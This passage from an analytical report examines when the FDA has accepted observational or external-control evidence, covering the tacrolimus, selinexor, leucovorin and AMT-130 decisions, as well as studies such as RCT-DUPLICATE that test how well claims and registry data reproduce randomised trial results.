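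Randomised trials in other organs served as confirmatory evidence. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Tacrolimus versus Ciclosporin as Primary Immunosuppression* pools such trials in liver transplant patients. After 12 months, 954 of 1,068 patients on tacrolimus were alive (89%), compared with 952 of 1,101 on ciclosporin, an older drug (86%). A registry could not reliably establish a difference this small, because doctors might have given the newer drug to healthier patients. The registry study also could not isolate tacrolimus's effect, because its patients took several drugs at once, but other published trials supported the drug's own contribution to combination treatment.

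The FDA classed the registry study as adequate and well-controlled because it was well designed, used reliable and relevant data, and had a suitable control. The registry included everyone, so the company could not pick favourable hospitals. Death and the loss of a transplant are also hard to misjudge, even for a doctor who believes in the drug.

Astellas had discussed the study design and planned analysis with the FDA several times. It also gave the agency patient-level data and its computer code, which the FDA used to repeat the analysis. By contrast, the FDA's new device guidance may allow companies to submit only totals.

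The approval was also a fairly safe decision. According to Astellas, more than 85% of lung transplant recipients in recent years had taken tacrolimus with mycophenolate and steroids. Because most patients already received this treatment and tacrolimus had 27 years of safety records, a mistake by the FDA would have exposed few additional people to harm.

### Selinexor and its external control

Selinexor is a pill for multiple myeloma, an incurable cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Its maker, Karyopharm, applied in August 2018 to sell it, relying mainly on a trial called STORM. All 122 patients in the main analysis took selinexor with dexamethasone, a steroid, after most other treatments had failed. STORM had no comparison group without selinexor, so it could show whether the cancer responded to treatment but not whether the drug helped patients live longer.

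Karyopharm tried to fill the gap with an *external control*, a comparison group taken from outside the study. It found 64 patients in a database of electronic health records run by the company Flatiron Health. Like the trial patients, they had taken the same five major myeloma drugs, and their cancer had become resistant. Median survival was 9.5 months in STORM and 3.7 months in the Flatiron group. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times.

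In the *NDA/BLA Multi-disciplinary Review and Evaluation* (2019), the FDA's reviewers explained why they considered the comparison inadequate for a regulatory decision. The agency first heard of the study when it received the finished report, so it could not be sure that Karyopharm had fixed its methods before seeing the results. If a company tries ten analyses and submits only the best one, a chance result can look like a drug effect.

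The two groups also differed in ways that favoured selinexor. STORM excluded anyone whom doctors expected to die within four months, while half of the Flatiron patients lived less than four months. Only STORM required adequate liver, kidney and bone marrow function. Karyopharm counted the 31% of Flatiron patients with no record of general fitness among the fittest. Of the 64 Flatiron patients, 27 never received another treatment, perhaps because they were already too ill.

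The trial patients had been through a median of seven earlier treatments, compared with five in the Flatiron group, and their diagnosis was 78 months old instead of 42. Although this made them look sicker, the reviewers pointed out that the comparison could have favoured selinexor, because someone who lives long enough to try seven treatments may have a slow-growing cancer.

### How immortal time bias works

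The reviewers' most technical objection concerned the date from which the study counted survival. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same cancer, and their last drug stops working on 1 January. Ann will die after one month and Bob after ten, whatever treatment they get. Both want to join a trial of a new drug, but enrolling takes two months. Ann dies before her first dose, so only Bob takes part. If the researchers count his survival from 1 January, average survival in the trial is ten months.

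Now suppose a database of health records contains two other patients with the same prospects. Neither has to survive a waiting period to be included, so both are counted, and their average survival is five and a half months. The new drug seems to add four and a half months of life even though it has no effect.

This error is called *immortal time bias*. Bob's first two months are "immortal" because he could not have died during them and still appeared in the trial. Researchers can avoid the error by counting from the first dose and comparing Bob only with people who start another treatment at the same stage. Bob and his counterpart in the database then both survive eight months. Changing only Bob's starting date would not be enough, because his eight months would still look better than the database average of five and a half.

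Karyopharm's study measured survival for STORM patients from the time their previous treatment failed, but included only those who survived until their first dose of selinexor. The first death or loss of contact in STORM came at about 1.2 months. By then, about 22% of the Flatiron patients had died or dropped out of the data.

As a rough calculation, suppose Flatiron patients die at a constant rate, with a median survival of 3.7 months. If we count only those who live at least 1.2 months, the median rises to 4.9, because the survivors still have a median of 3.7 months ahead of them. If we count only those who live at least four months, as STORM's rule on life expectancy was meant to ensure, it rises to 7.7. Doctors can't predict death that accurately, so the rule's real effect was smaller. But these two requirements, rather than selinexor, could plausibly account for much of the gap between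 3.7 and 9.5 months.

Richardson, Jagannath and colleagues (2020), in *Overall survival with oral selinexor plus low‐dose dexamethasone versus real‐world therapy*, later published the company's comparison, including a version with a better starting point. It measured survival from the first treatment after the cancer had become resistant to all three main classes of drug, and kept only patients who had such a treatment, 64 from STORM and 36 from Flatiron. The gap in median survival narrowed from 6.4 months to 4.6. After statistical adjustment, the death rate on selinexor was about a third of the rate on other treatments, but the margin of error ran from 9% to 115% of that rate, which includes no benefit.

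Their paper also reports that the 58 STORM patients left out of the stricter comparison had waited a median of 5.3 months between reaching that stage of resistance and starting selinexor. These patients, almost half of the trial, had typically already outlived the median Flatiron patient before they took the drug.

### What the selinexor approval rested on

The FDA's outside advisers voted to delay approval of selinexor until results were available from BOSTON, a randomised trial. Karyopharm then sent the agency early data from BOSTON on how often the cancer responded. In July 2019 the FDA granted accelerated approval for a narrower group than the company had asked for, limited to adults who had tried at least four treatments and whose cancer resisted at least five drugs from three classes (FDA, 2019).

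The approval rested on the response rate in STORM, with support from the BOSTON data. In the narrower group, 25.3% of patients responded, for a median of 3.8 months. Advanced myeloma that has resisted several drugs rarely improves on its own, so a response is evidence of the drug's effect even without a control group. The trial could not support a claim about survival in the same way, because patients at this stage can live for a few weeks or for more than a year on the same treatment.

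Every STORM patient also took dexamethasone, which made it harder to attribute responses to selinexor. In an earlier study, only 1 of 56 patients assigned to selinexor alone had responded, and that patient turned out to be taking dexamethasone too. In STORM, 60% of patients had a serious adverse event. The FDA judged the risk acceptable only for people who had run out of approved options, and it required further trials, including one of lower doses.

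BOSTON eventually randomised 402 patients. Those who took selinexor with two standard drugs went a median of 13.9 months before their disease worsened, compared with 9.3 months on the standard drugs alone, according to *Novel Non-Immunologic Agents for Relapsed and Refractory Multiple Myeloma*, so selinexor does act against the cancer. However, Elfar, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of selinexor’s clinical trial portfolio*, found no disease in which trials had shown that it improved overall survival. This does not directly refute the Flatiron comparison, because BOSTON used a different dose and combination in patients at an earlier stage. But anyone who believed that selinexor more than halved the death rate would have expected some trial to show a survival benefit.

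### Leucovorin: the announcement and the approval

Leucovorin is a form of folic acid that doctors have used for decades, mainly to reduce the side effects of certain cancer drugs. Some doctors have also given it to people with cerebral folate deficiency, a condition in which too little of the vitamin folate reaches the brain. Its symptoms include seizures, movement problems and delayed development, and some patients have features of autism.

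On 22 September 2025 Makary, then head of the FDA, told a White House press conference that the agency was changing leucovorin's label so that children with autism could receive it. He expected "hundreds of thousands of kids" to benefit. Nobody had yet applied for the new use, but several accounts treat this announcement as the approval, including *Experts raise concerns over lower evidentiary standard for FDA’s leucovorin approval* (Craven, 2026).

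The approval came on 10 March 2026 and was much narrower, covering people with cerebral folate deficiency who have a confirmed variant in the FOLR1 gene. A senior FDA official put the frequency at less than one in a million, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA approves leucovorin for ultrarare cerebral folate deficiency subset without clinical trial* (2026). That would be fewer than about 340 people in the United States. The agency had considered a broad autism label, but its reviewers found the best data and the largest effects in patients with the variant.

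By then the announcement had probably affected prescribing. A study in *The Lancet*, cited by Fierce Pharma, found that leucovorin prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 rose 71% in about 11 weeks after the press conference. The researchers cautioned that they could not prove the cause, but the timing fits the publicity, and children with the gene variant are probably too few to explain the rise.

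### The evidence from 46 published cases

FDA staff initiated this approval, which no company had planned to seek. They searched the medical literature and then asked GSK, which originally developed the brand-name drug but no longer makes it, to submit the case reports, and GSK did. Manufacturers of generic leucovorin generally have to carry the same label, so the approval also covers their versions.

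The FDA identified 46 patients with the variant who had received leucovorin by various routes. Of the 27 who took only the oral form, 24 improved, with fewer or milder seizures or better movement, communication or behaviour. The label does not report that the other three got worse. If the 27 were a random sample, the true improvement rate would probably lie between about 71% and 98%.

They were not a random sample, though. Doctors are more likely to write up a patient who recovers than one who does not, and journals are more likely to publish the recovery. Twenty-one unpublished failures would lower the rate from 89% to 50%. BioSpace reported that doctors had diagnosed the condition in fewer than 50 people worldwide, which would limit how many cases could be missing. But that figure may come largely from published reports, and a frequency just below one in a million would mean thousands of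 patients around the world.

The better argument for the approval is that the condition normally gets worse without treatment, so even a patient who stays the same has done better than expected. If untreated patients almost never improve, selective publication can exaggerate how often leucovorin works, but it cannot easily account for two dozen improvements if the drug is useless.

The biology supports the same conclusion. The gene variant impairs the transport of folate into the brain, but leucovorin can still get in. FDA officials said that the level of a form of folate in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord had returned to normal in 80% of patients. Wishful thinking is much less likely to distort a laboratory measurement than a doctor's or parent's impression of a child's behaviour.

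### The critics and the FDA's reply

Daniel Aaron, of the University of Utah's law school, and colleagues argued against the decision in the medical journal *JAMA*. They said the evidence was weaker than in earlier disputed approvals, such as that of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, because the companies in those cases had at least run trials. Craven reports that they also expected companies to start sending the FDA case reports in place of trials and to cite leucovorin as a precedent when the agency turned them down.

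Reshma Ramachandran of Yale, who was not involved in the article, told Craven that the evidence amounted to a few dozen anecdotes about very different patients. She also objected that the agency had apparently reached its conclusion before looking for evidence. A BioSpace report citing STAT News supports her second objection. It says that the head of the FDA's drug centre asked staff in August 2025 to look for a way to approve leucovorin for autism, and that the plan to approve it for cerebral folate deficiency was a compromise.

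These criticisms date from January 2026, before the FDA narrowed the approval to the gene variant and the final label set out the 27 cases. The final decision is easier to defend than the one they addressed.

The FDA replied that it had kept "the same evidentiary standards". Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, called the case a good example of real-world evidence leading to approval when the benefit is clear compared with the normal course of the disease. Officials told reporters that a randomised trial would be very difficult because the condition is so rare, and that giving some patients a placebo would be unethical. They also said that the large effects helped overcome the limits of the data.

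The FDA probably has the better argument about whether leucovorin helps people with the variant. The drug replaces something these patients lack, and it is cheap and familiar. The critics have a stronger case about the process. When a regulator announces its conclusion in advance, its reviewers have a reason to reach it, and no later analysis can show how they would have judged the same 46 cases without that pressure. The rise in prescriptions also suggests that an official statement may affect patients far beyond those named on a label.

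### uniQure and the changing view of external controls

The FDA's treatment of another company, uniQure, made the leucovorin decision look inconsistent. uniQure's AMT-130 is an experimental gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that steadily worsens. Surgeons deliver it into the brain in a single operation, and it reduces how much protein the faulty gene produces.

One of uniQure's studies had a randomised control group, in which ten patients had sham surgery, but four of them crossed over to the treatment after about a year. For longer-term results, the company used an external control, matching its patients with similar people in Enroll-HD, an observational study of Huntington's disease. In September 2025 it reported that, in 12 patients on the high dose, the disease had progressed 75% more slowly over three years than in the matched controls.

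BioSpace's *uniQure eyes UK approval for embattled Huntington’s gene therapy after FDA quarrel* reports that the FDA had previously agreed to the protocols and statistical analyses. In November 2025 the agency told uniQure that it no longer considered the data adequate for an application. HDBuzz's *The road ahead for uniQure* (2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the company disclosed minutes of a meeting in which the FDA again called the data insufficient. The agency wanted a randomised trial with sham surgery, and it approved leucovorin eight days after uniQure's disclosure.

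The FDA had refused to accept uniQure's external control as a sufficient basis for filing an application. The company had not yet filed one, though people often call the decision a rejection of its application. Prasad, then head of the biologics centre, said that AMT-130 did not qualify for a new pathway for treatments tailored to individual patients. Fierce Pharma noted that leucovorin is not tailored to individuals either, yet officials had cited the same pathway to explain its approval. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of bioethics and law, told BioSpace that only politics could explain the difference.

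It would have been reasonable to demand stronger evidence for AMT-130 than for leucovorin even if politics had played no part. Leucovorin patients often improved, while AMT-130 patients declined more slowly than expected, and a slower decline is much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between patients. Wrongly approving AMT-130 would also expose people to brain surgery, whereas leucovorin is a familiar pill.

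The FDA reversed its position in June 2026, after Makary and Prasad had left, and agreed that the three-year data from 12 patients could be the main basis for an application. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) reported that some analysts saw the new leadership as more flexible. BioCentury (2026) described the reversal as a useful precedent for other companies using external controls. uniQure applied for accelerated approval in September. The FDA has accepted the filing, though this does not mean that it is convinced, and is due to decide by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

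Later results show how much can depend on the choice of external control. In September 2026 uniQure (2026) compared 12 high-dose patients with an updated set of Enroll-HD patients after four years. On the study's main scale, the disease had progressed 44% more slowly in the treated patients, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.144). When the company compared the same treated patients with its earlier Enroll-HD control group, the estimate was 54% (*p* = 0.041).

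uniQure blames missing data. By four years, 53% of the data in the updated control group were missing, and people who left had been getting worse faster than those who stayed. The remaining controls would then look healthier than they should, which would make the treatment look less effective. This is plausible. The controls had lost 1.39 points on the scale after three years and only 1.61 after four, and Huntington's disease does not normally slow down like that.

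The treated patients' own results are less reassuring, with an average loss of 0.28 points after three years and 0.90 after four. The three-year average includes three extra patients, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the benefit may be fading. The advantage held up better on a separate measure of everyday abilities. A planned trial of about 200 patients, with roughly a third receiving standard care, should give a clearer answer.

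### What the accepted cases had in common

The FDA's decisions on tacrolimus and leucovorin suggest five conditions under which it will accept this sort of evidence. The table compares those two cases with the survival claim for selinexor, which the agency rejected, and AMT-130, on which it has not yet decided.

| Condition | Tacrolimus | Leucovorin | Selinexor survival claim | AMT-130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
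| Large effect | About 90% kept the transplant for a year | 24 of 27 improved | Moderate, and partly an artefact | Large at three years, uncertain at four |
| Predictable course without treatment | Rejection | Steady worsening | Death likely, but timing varies widely | Steady decline, but speed varies |
| Known mechanism | Suppresses the immune attack | Supplies the missing vitamin | Plausible hypothesis | Lowers the protein made by the faulty gene |
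| Prior safety data | 27 years on the market | Decades of use | None from earlier approved use | None from earlier approved use |
| Checkable records | Patient-level data and code | Published case reports | Gaps in the data and no plan filed in advance | Many control patients lost by four years |

The value of a large effect can be put in numbers. Suppose a treatment does nothing, but some hidden trait multiplies the risk of a bad outcome by *F*. Let *u* be the share of untreated people with the trait and *t* the share of treated people with it. The untreated will then seem to have a risk higher by the ratio

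(1 + *u*(*F* − 1)) / (1 + *t*(*F* − 1)).

For the useless pill, where the hidden trait was frailty, *F* is 4, *u* is 80% and *t* is 20%. The formula gives 3.4/1.6, or about 2.1, which matches the false benefit in the table of deaths. This ratio can never exceed *F* or *u*/*t*. To account for all of a tenfold difference, a hidden trait would have to multiply the risk at least tenfold and be at least ten times as common among the untreated as among the treated.

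If we assume, purely for illustration, that 90% of transplanted lungs would fail within a year without immunosuppression, then tacrolimus patients did about ten times better. No ordinary difference between patients could produce that. In the selinexor comparison published by Richardson and colleagues, about 57% of the Flatiron patients and 32% of the trial patients had died within six months. A difference in general health could easily explain that ratio of about 1.8.

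The need for a predictable outcome without treatment may be the hardest condition to apply to AI. Doctors know what happens after a lung transplant without immunosuppression, but a programmer without an AI assistant might finish a job quickly, slowly or not at all.

Prior safety data are less essential than the table suggests. The FDA's *CDER Drug Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence* includes Kygevvi, a drug for a rare genetic disease, which the agency first approved in November 2025. The main evidence was a comparison of survival between 78 treated patients and 78 matched untreated ones, mostly from medical records and published cases. Some of the treated patients came from a clinical trial and a pre-approval access programme, so the FDA did not rely on ordinary commercial use to learn about the drug's safety.

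Gamifant, a drug for a dangerous overreaction of the immune system, is on the same list and contrasts with selinexor. Two studies of the drug had no control group and narrowly missed their statistical target. The FDA recommended finding a control, and the company collected medical charts from nine centres in North America and Europe. The agency accepted the comparison despite some limitations, because patients for whom steroids had failed were unlikely to recover completely without a new treatment. An external control can therefore make up for a borderline result when reviewers help shape the comparison and already know roughly what result to expect.

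The FDA's acceptance of a study does not prove that its conclusion was right. Nobody has since run a randomised trial of tacrolimus against no treatment in lung transplant patients, or of leucovorin in people with the gene variant, and probably nobody will. The conditions describe when the agency has been willing to trust observational evidence. To find out how often such evidence is correct, researchers need to compare observational and randomised results for the same treatments.

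## Randomised trials repeated with insurance claims data

Researchers can test how reliable observational evidence is by checking whether it gives the same answers as randomised trials with known results. The FDA funded one such project, RCT-DUPLICATE, run mainly from Harvard Medical School. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports its results for 32 drug trials. Thirty had finished before the team began, and two were still running.

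The team used *claims data*, the records insurers keep of patients' diagnoses and the treatments they are billed for. The data came from two commercial databases and Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans.

### How the team imitated a trial

The researchers picked trials they had a fair chance of imitating with claims data. The drugs, the outcome and the main entry criteria all had to appear in the records, which had to cover enough patients to give the new study at least as much statistical power as the original. A trial of a painkiller would probably fail this test, because insurers don't record how much pain a patient is in. The researchers call their sample highly selected, so the success rate is closer to a best case than an average.

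For each trial, the researchers listed the eligibility criteria, treatments, outcomes and length of follow-up, then looked for the nearest equivalents in the insurance claims. They registered each plan publicly before comparing outcomes between the treatments, so they couldn't run several analyses and keep the one closest to the trial's result. However, they already knew the results of 30 of the trials when they wrote the plans.

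The studies compared *new users* of one drug with new users of another. New users are people who have just started taking a drug. Starting follow-up at the first prescription avoids immortal time bias and excludes long-term users, who have already shown they can tolerate the drug. Ten of the trials had used a placebo, which doctors do not ordinarily prescribe. For these, the team replaced the placebo group with new users of a drug that should have no effect on the outcome.

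To deal with confounding, the team used *propensity scores*. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with certain recorded characteristics receives one treatment instead of the other:

*e*(*x*) = P(treated | characteristics *x*).

In the earlier example of the useless pill, 800 of 1,000 healthy people took it, so each healthy person has a score of 0.8. Each frail person has a score of 0.2. A researcher pairs people who took the pill with people who have the same score but did not take it, and leaves out anyone without a partner. This gives 200 healthy pairs and 200 frail pairs. Among the 400 people who took the pill, 10 healthy and 40 frail people die, and the same numbers die among the 400 who did not, so the false benefit disappears. If nobody had recorded frailty, everyone would have a score of 0.5, and matching would not remove the false benefit.

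RCT-DUPLICATE tried to balance more than 100 characteristics in this way, and paired patients only if their scores were within about one percentage point.

### Measuring agreement

Most of the results are *hazard ratios*, which compare the rate of an event in two groups over time. In LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, the hazard ratio for heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 0.87, meaning that patients on the drug had these events at 87% of the rate of patients on placebo.

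The team chose three yes-or-no measures in advance:

- **Significance agreement:** both studies support the same conclusion about whether the drug has an effect. Partial agreement counts too, where the claims study suggests that a drug is better and the trial showed only that it is not unacceptably worse.
- **Estimate agreement:** the result from claims data falls inside the trial's 95% margin of error.
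- **Standardised difference agreement:** the gap between the two results is no larger than chance would normally produce.

The standardised difference is

*z* = (*θ*<sub>trial</sub> − *θ*<sub>claims</sub>) / √(*σ*²<sub>trial</sub> + *σ*²<sub>claims</sub>),

where *θ* is usually the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio and *σ*² is its variance. The studies agree if *z* is between −1.96 and 1.96. For LEADER, the claims data gave a hazard ratio of 0.82. The two logarithms, −0.139 and −0.198, differ by 0.059, and the combined standard error is 0.065, so *z* is 0.90 and the studies agree.

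Even a perfect imitation of a trial would sometimes fail to match its result. If researchers ran the same trial twice with the same number of patients, the second estimate would fall inside the first trial's margin of error only about 83% of the time. If the second study were enormous, the figure would approach 95%.

| | All 32 trials | 16 close imitations | 16 looser imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
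| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Significance agreement, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference agreement | 75% | 88% | 69% |

The estimate agreement of 88% for the close imitations is about what one would expect from repeating the trials themselves, which is impressive for billing records. However, the researchers drew the line between close and loose imitations after the fact, which makes it easier to choose one that makes the method look good. The overall correlation is also sensitive to outliers, ranging from 0.44 to 0.86 when the team removed one or two of them.

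Agreement can also mean little when the trial is imprecise. PRONOUNCE, a trial on the heart risks of two prostate cancer drugs, stopped early with a hazard ratio of 1.28 and a confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.79. The claims estimate of 1.35 agreed with it on all three measures, but the interval was so wide that disagreement was very unlikely.

### Where adjustment worked and where it failed

| Trial | Trial result | Claims data before matching | Claims data after matching | *z* |
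|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| EMPA-REG | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| PARADIGM-HF | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 | −3.42 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 3.16 |
| ONTARGET | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 3.46 |
| IMPACT | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 | −5.46 |

In the claims data used to repeat LEADER, liraglutide appeared to cut cardiovascular events by 43% before patients were matched and by 18% afterwards, compared with 13% in the trial. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences between the patients that the records could capture. Matching had a similar effect in the repeat of EMPA-REG, a trial of the diabetes drug empagliflozin. The estimated reduction fell from 37% to 17%, very close to the trial's 14%, and the claims study and the trial agreed on every measure.

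PARADIGM-HF compared a new heart failure drug, sacubitril/valsartan, with an older one. The trial found that the new drug reduced cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays for heart failure by 20%. The claims study found no benefit, so a regulator who relied on it would have rejected an effective drug. Matching moved the claims estimate further from the trial's result.

One problem was that claims data do not record the cause of death, so the researchers had to count deaths from any cause. This would tend to hide part of a benefit confined to the heart, but probably not all of it. The trial had also admitted only patients who could tolerate both drugs, and those patients cannot be identified from the records. Doctors may also have given the new drug to patients who were sicker in ways that billing codes don't show.

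SAVOR-TIMI is a clearer case of confounding. The trial found that the diabetes drug saxagliptin had no effect on cardiovascular events, but the claims data suggested a 19% reduction. The team had used a much cheaper, older class of drugs as a substitute for placebo. Patients who get an expensive new drug tend to be wealthier, and claims data contain little information about income. The team had expected this problem and rated the comparison as poor.

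ONTARGET is more worrying, because the claims study counted as a close imitation of the trial. The trial compared two established blood pressure drugs and found no difference between them. In the claims data, one appeared 17% better, even after matching. Good records of the treatments and the outcome make an error less likely, but they don't rule one out.

The IMPACT trial and the claims study that repeated it found significant effects in opposite directions. The trial tested a three-drug inhaler against two-drug inhalers for chronic lung disease. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, call it a "take-away-what-works" trial because 38% of the patients were already on three drugs. Those among them who were assigned to two drugs lost one, and some may have got worse as a result. The trial therefore partly measured the harm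 of stopping a drug, while the claims study measured what happened to people who started one. Doctors are also more likely to add a third drug when a patient is deteriorating, which would make the three-drug inhaler look worse in the claims data. For these reasons, neither result reliably shows whether a typical patient should add a third drug.

Some other disagreements also arose because the trial and the claims study addressed different questions. HORIZON, a trial of the osteoporosis drug zoledronic acid, found a hazard ratio of 0.59 for hip fractures over 36 months. The claims study found 0.75, but it followed patients for a much shorter time, and the drug's benefit takes time to appear. Franklin (2025), in *Nonrandomized Real-World Evidence on Medications and the RCT DUPLICATE Project*, compared the two studies at 18 months and found a hazard ratio of 0.75 in both.

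*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a later analysis of 29 of the 32 pairs, linked much of the disagreement to three features of the trials: treatment began in hospital, where claims data do not record individual drugs; patients had to stop their usual medicine on entry; or effects appeared late. A reviewer can check for all three before seeing any results.

Trials can also disagree with each other. The EINSTEIN trials tested the blood thinner rivaroxaban in people with clots in the legs and in people with clots in the lungs. The hazard ratios for another clot were 0.68 in the leg trial and 1.12 in the lung trial, while the claims data gave 0.75 and 0.67. RCT-DUPLICATE counts the lung mismatch as a failure of the claims data, but the trial's result may have been due to chance.

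### The attempt to repeat 141 cancer trials

Kumar, Guss and colleagues were much less selective in *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2020). They tried to repeat 141 randomised trials cited in American cancer guidelines, using the National Cancer Database, a registry of patients' tumours, treatments and survival. The trials had 85,118 patients in total, and the registry analyses had more than 1.3 million.

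The registry's hazard ratio fell inside the trial's margin of error for 56% of the trials before adjustment, 64% with propensity scores and 70% with a standard regression model. But the correlation between the registry's results and the trials' results was only 0.17 before adjustment and about 0.25 after it, so the registry was almost no help in predicting what a trial had found, even though the rates of agreement were similar to the 66% in RCT-DUPLICATE.

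The two findings are compatible because many of the trials were small, with a median of 396 patients. If 200 of those patients died, a hazard ratio of 0.80 would have a margin of error from about 0.61 to 1.06, and any registry result in that range would count as agreement. The typical registry analysis had 6,543 patients. If it had measured the same thing as the trial, its result should have fallen within the trial's margin of error about 94% of the time.

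The registry lacked much of what a doctor considers when choosing a treatment, including smoking, body weight and how well patients could look after themselves. It recorded that someone had chemotherapy but not which drugs they received. Kumar and colleagues also counted survival from diagnosis, which favours any treatment that patients must live long enough to receive. They looked for features of the trials, including this one, that would predict agreement, and found none.

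### Treatments that made no difference

The published measures partly obscure a pattern that is important to regulators. The table below groups the trials by whether they found a statistically significant difference between treatments, and counts the results of the adjusted observational analyses in each group. It leaves out two RCT-DUPLICATE trials for which the databases gave contradictory results.

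| Result of the randomised trial | Observational result | RCT-DUPLICATE | Cancer registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | Same direction | 11 of 16 (69%) | 30 of 49 (61%) |
| | No significant difference | 4 | 18 |
| | Opposite direction | 1 | 1 |
| No significant difference | No significant difference | 6 of 14 (43%) | 35 of 92 (38%) |
| | Significant difference | 8 | 57 |

In RCT-DUPLICATE, when a trial found no significant difference, the claims study usually found one. This happened eight times, and each time the claims result favoured the drug under test. Seven of the eight still count towards the 75% significance agreement, mostly as partial agreement, because the drug had at least met the trial's standard for being no worse than its comparator. A reader who saw only the claims study would have concluded that the drug was better.

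Some of these benefits may be real, since a small trial can miss a modest effect. But observational studies are often so large that even a slight bias produces a statistically significant result. The similar pattern in two very different projects suggests that this is a general weakness of observational studies.

In the earlier example of a drug with a 60% chance of working, releasing it immediately saved more lives than waiting for a trial only if the records revealed at least 70% of failures. Here the observational data identified about 40% of the treatments for which trials had found no significant difference. The comparison is rough, because a drug that kills people is easier to spot than one that does nothing. Still, anyone who proposes releasing a product early and using records to catch mistakes should explain why their records would do better than these.

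### Hormone therapy and the target trial

Researchers later corrected much of the error in the observational studies of hormone therapy after the menopause. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 summary of those studies put the risk of coronary heart disease among women on combined hormones at 0.66 times that of other women. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women, reported an increased risk, with a hazard ratio of 1.29.

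Timing was an important cause of the error, along with the differences in health and wealth between women who chose hormones and those who didn't. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that the observational studies mostly began with women who were already taking hormones. The extra heart attacks came in the first years of use, so many women who were vulnerable to them never entered the studies as current users.

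Suppose that, among 1,000 women who start hormones, 25 have a heart attack in the first year and 8 in each later year, compared with 10 a year among 1,000 women who never start. Over five years, there will be 57 heart attacks among the women who start hormones and 50 among those who don't, so a trial that follows everyone from the first pill will show harm. If a study instead begins following women in their second year on hormones, it will miss the first-year heart attacks and show a 20% benefit, with 8 heart attacks a year against 10.

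*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit, as if it were the trial. According to *Probing the Pre-diagnostic Phase of Parkinson's Disease in Population-Based Studies*, differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely account for the remaining gap. The reanalysis came six years after the trial, so the researchers already knew the result they were trying to explain.

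Researchers call this method *target trial emulation*. They first write down the trial they would have run if they could:

1. who may enter
2. which treatments the trial would compare
3. how it would assign people to them
4. when follow-up starts and ends
5. what counts as an outcome
6. how to analyse the results.

Researchers then imitate each part of the trial's design with the data they have. They cannot copy random assignment, so they adjust for recorded differences between the groups and hope that this is enough. RCT-DUPLICATE used the same approach, but to imitate real trials.

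Target trial emulation prevents design mistakes, such as starting follow-up at the wrong time, but it can't supply missing information. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) gives the example of smoking, which almost every study of heart drugs adjusts for. In the electronic records of one New York hospital, 36.4% of smoking entries were "unknown", and 54.5% of patients had implausible changes, such as from current smoker to never having smoked. The method also can't blind patients or doctors to the treatment. In one study, people who started statins were 46% more likely to receive a diagnosis of dementia, possibly because they were watching for side effects and saw a doctor sooner.

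Vart prefers the word "approximation" because "emulation" may lead readers to treat such a study as equal to a trial. This seems sensible, but Vart goes too far in likening the looser imitations in RCT-DUPLICATE to a coin flip. Their agreement with the trials scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.89 for the close imitations.

The dispute over hormones continues. In November 2025 the FDA began removing statements about cardiovascular disease from the drugs' most prominent warning. Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy* reports that health officials also pointed to studies suggesting that hormones protect the heart, and that an outside expert disputed that evidence. Removing a warning on the grounds that the harm depends on age is easier to defend than claiming again that hormones protect the heart.

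### Predictions and newer replications

A researcher who already knows a trial's result may steer the analysis towards it without noticing. To address this, the RCT-DUPLICATE team set out to predict the results of seven trials that were still running. By the webinar in April 2026, six of the trials had results, one of them interim. For four of the six, the prediction fell within the trial's margin of error.

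The most accurate prediction was for SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets for people with diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. The raw claims data gave a hazard ratio of 0.54, the adjusted prediction was 0.85, and the trial found 0.86. For COBRRA-VTE, which compared bleeding on two blood thinners, the prediction had the right direction but understated the difference (0.67, when the trial found 0.44). For GRADE, a trial of diabetes drugs, the prediction was no difference (1.01), but the trial found a clear one (0.79). Six trials are too few to establish a success rate, but they are fairer tests than the 30 trials whose results were already known.

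Other teams have had more mixed results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 publications. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close imitations. On average, the imitations neither overstated nor understated the trials' results by much, but about 40% were off by 20% or more. Only 17 of the 49 publications had a public protocol, and researchers may have left failed imitations unpublished, so the actual agreement could be worse.

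Their review also cites an earlier study of 16 comparisons in which the observational work was published before the corresponding trial, when nobody knew the trial's result. The observational studies overstated the effect on deaths by about 31%. A regulator deciding whether to do without a trial is closer to this situation, because the trial's result is also unknown. However, most of those studies predate target trial emulation, and modern methods might do better.

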